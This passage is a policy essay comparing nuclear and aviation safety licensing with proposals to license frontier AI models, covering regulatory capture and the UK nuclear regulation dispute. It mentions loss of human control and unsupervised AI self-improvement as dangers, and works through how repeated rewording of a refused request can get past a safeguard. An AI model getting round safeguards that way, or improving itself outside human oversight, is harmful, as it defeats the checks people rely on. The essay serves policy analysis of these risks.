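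A ban is easy to understand, compliance is easy to check, and nobody has to estimate a failure rate. But a ban can leave people exposed to a danger that the AI would have reduced. Banning the leak detector, for example, would keep the accident rate at one in 10,000 years. A ban defined by technology would also treat the small ACAS Xu networks, which engineers can partly verify, the same as a large language model.

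| Position | Closest supporters | Result for the leak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Same standard | Khlaaf and West | No credit until it passes about 3,000 simulated leaks without a miss |
| Certify the whole system | CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Allowed as an extra trip if it causes fewer than nine false trips in ten years |
| New AI standards | EASA; SAE and EUROCAE | Waits for a standard that covers such a critical function |
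| Bar from critical functions | European Cockpit Association; CISA and partners for language models | Excluded under a strict ban, so small leaks go unnoticed |

The whole-system approach gives the best answer for this detector, provided that the plant's safety case relies on it no more than the evidence supports and the plant removes no other protection. A ban is easier to justify when the AI can block or delay a safety function and nothing independent would catch its mistakes. Such a ban should specify what evidence would lift it, because otherwise it could remain in place after the missing evidence becomes available.

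### Licensing general-purpose models

A separate proposal would license the most powerful AI models themselves, whatever they are later used for. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that advanced models, like aeroplanes, should have to pass technical tests and that the government should be able to block or reverse their release. The rules would apply above a threshold of computing power. Testers would look for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

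In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Stanton gives the details:

- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block internal training as well as release.
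- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would also regulate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit might be a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait. The investment writer Michael Parekh, in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), describes the powers over training as close to a "license to train". These powers go further than aviation law, which lets a manufacturer build a prototype before it has a type certificate. Parekh also notes that OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day but named no one to enforce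 them.

Amodei's main argument for mandatory standards is that one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others are careful. The case for covering internal models is also strong, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before its release. A reactor licence likewise covers the fuel in the core before the plant has sold any electricity. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, a problem that embedded evaluators could reduce.

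#### No defined function

A general-purpose model has no single function, so an assessor cannot list its failure conditions or calculate its probability of failure on demand. Amodei in effect proposes testing for a few specific dangers instead. Nuclear law offers a precedent by requiring a company to have a licence to possess more than small amounts of enriched uranium, whatever it plans to do with it. Amodei says the most powerful AI may eventually need rules more like those for nuclear materials that could become weapons.

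This answer makes a licence possible but limits what it would show. The four dangers do not include a wrong answer about a feedwater valve, so a plant that relied on a licensed model's advice would need separate evidence for that use. Similarly, a uranium licence does not show that a reactor's trip system works.

#### No agreed design basis

A reactor designer can look up how strong an earthquake a building must survive, but there is no equivalent figure for how capable an attacker a model's safeguards must withstand. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control* (2026) argues that frontier AI is already exposing the limits of current testing.

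Suppose a model refuses 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. A single request then has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Someone who can reword the request 1,000 times, with the same chance each time, succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The same safeguard therefore looks strong or weak depending on the number of attempts assumed in testing. A law that forbids "unacceptable risk" does not set that number, so someone still has to choose it.

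The history of nuclear power offers a partial answer, since US reactors were already generating electricity before anyone had calculated their overall risk. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) recounts that the engineer Chauncey Starr set out a framework for risk analysis in 1969 and that the first full probabilistic assessment of reactor accidents followed in 1975. That study relied on poor data and overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island then occurred, and it was of a type that the study had rated among the most probable. Licensing can therefore start before risk estimates are reliable, but early estimates may be wrong, and regulators may ignore accurate ones.

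#### Cost and slower adoption

If safety-critical software really costs 20 to 30 times more than ordinary software, applying the same process to every AI product would stop most of them. A computing-power threshold avoids this by limiting the rules to a few large developers. For those companies, delay would be a bigger problem than the expense. If a developer finished a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would make each model unavailable for research for about half the time before the next one was finished.

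Slower development also delays tools that could prevent accidents, such as better diagnostic aids for reactor operators. Amodei partly shares this concern: for medicines and other products that AI helps to create, he worries more about slow regulators than about missed risks. Requiring a licence for the underlying model would do little to slow a small network trained on one plant's pumps, because the network would fall far below the threshold. The requirement could delay a better document assistant, but plants can keep using the older model in the meantime.

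#### Regulatory capture

According to AIAIAI.FYI, White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. In September, Sacks had said that developers should ensure their own technology is safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but argues against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

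It is reasonable to suspect a large AI company of supporting regulation to protect itself, because it can spread the cost of compliance over more customers than a new competitor can. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to go further in most areas, and as saying that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted a federal licence for its own protection would want the opposite. Mowshowitz supports both conditions but considers Anthropic's own safety practices far from adequate, which is a reason not to use them as the legal standard.

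Developers could still capture the testers. If developers choose and pay the licensed organisations that test their models, a strict tester may lose business. Aviation regulators already let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, and the FAA failed to correct the grade Boeing gave MCAS. Parekh compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks. That comparison is reassuring only if the evaluators report to the government and do not depend on the company for their next job.

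### The dispute over nuclear regulation itself

Anyone who proposes nuclear-style licensing for AI assumes that it works well for nuclear power. Two publications of November 2025 disagree about that.

Guerra and Khlaaf defend the existing rules against efforts to build reactors faster, and they attribute those efforts largely to the AI industry's demand for electricity. Executive Order 14300, for example, gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a reactor of any type. The order also criticises the linear no-threshold model, under which cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and no dose is entirely safe. Regulators use this model to justify keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, which means weighing each further reduction against its cost.

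Critics of the model point out that evidence of harm at low doses is weak or inconclusive. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the alternatives lack good human data too, and that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the model. They warn that assuming less harm from radiation would make accidents look less serious in risk assessments, which would lead to designs with fewer protections. In their view, nuclear power owes its safety record to these practices.

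The UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, took a much less favourable view of how regulation works in practice. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) calls the UK the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. The taskforce blames regulators who make costly decisions out of proportion to the risk, and laws that put process before outcomes. It says the system punishes failure but cannot reward success, which gives everyone reason to be cautious. ONR, the regulator under review, said the central finding was that the framework had become "more process-heavy than the actual risks warranted" (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). The government accepted all 47 recommendations. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time, according to World Nuclear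 News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*.

Guerra and Khlaaf had answered an earlier version of this argument, which appeared in the taskforce's interim report. They wrote that where companies or regulators are too cautious, people should correct the practice and leave the standard unchanged. They added that the principle already allows a plant to stop reducing doses when the cost becomes unreasonable, and that critics wrongly blame it for delays with many causes. The taskforce replied in its final report that it does not intend to weaken safety. It expects safety to improve as people spend less time on duplicated work and more on the largest risks.

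Neither side has shown which rules prevent accidents. A good safety record is consistent with some rules being essential and others useless, and the same is true of DO-178C's objectives. The taskforce's main text does not cite the evidence for its case studies, partly to protect the people who supplied it, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a particular decision was excessive. However, the taskforce's finding is more persuasive because the regulator it criticised has repeated the finding without disputing it.

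They disagree most over who should decide how much risk is tolerable. The taskforce wants the government to set a national standard instead of leaving this to individual regulators. Guerra and Khlaaf want elected representatives, regulators and experts to deliberate, and fear that a government eager to win an AI race will accept too much risk on the public's behalf. An AI licence would raise the same question. An elected government has the better claim to set the limit, but a regulator needs enough independence to refuse a model that exceeds it, even if ministers want it approved.

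The two sides agree on the purpose of a safety case. Guerra and Khlaaf write that its documents exist so that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. The taskforce wants the safety case to become a working document for the plant again, rather than "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". An AI developer could file thousands of pages and still not achieve this purpose if nobody deciding whether to release the model could explain why it is safe.

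The taskforce and the AI Now Institute also disagree about using AI to write such documents. The taskforce wants the industry to make the most of digital technology, including AI as a tool for safety experts. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI in permitting, arguing that even small errors could have catastrophic results. The institute cites studies of language models' errors in general, which are weak evidence of how many mistakes an engineer would miss when reviewing a licence application. Its better argument, from Guerra and Khlaaf, is that an engineer who has not worked out why a plant is safe may not notice when the text is wrong. This is a reason to keep AI from writing the safety argument, but a much weaker reason to forbid software that finds old test reports, since the engineer can then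 read the reports themselves.
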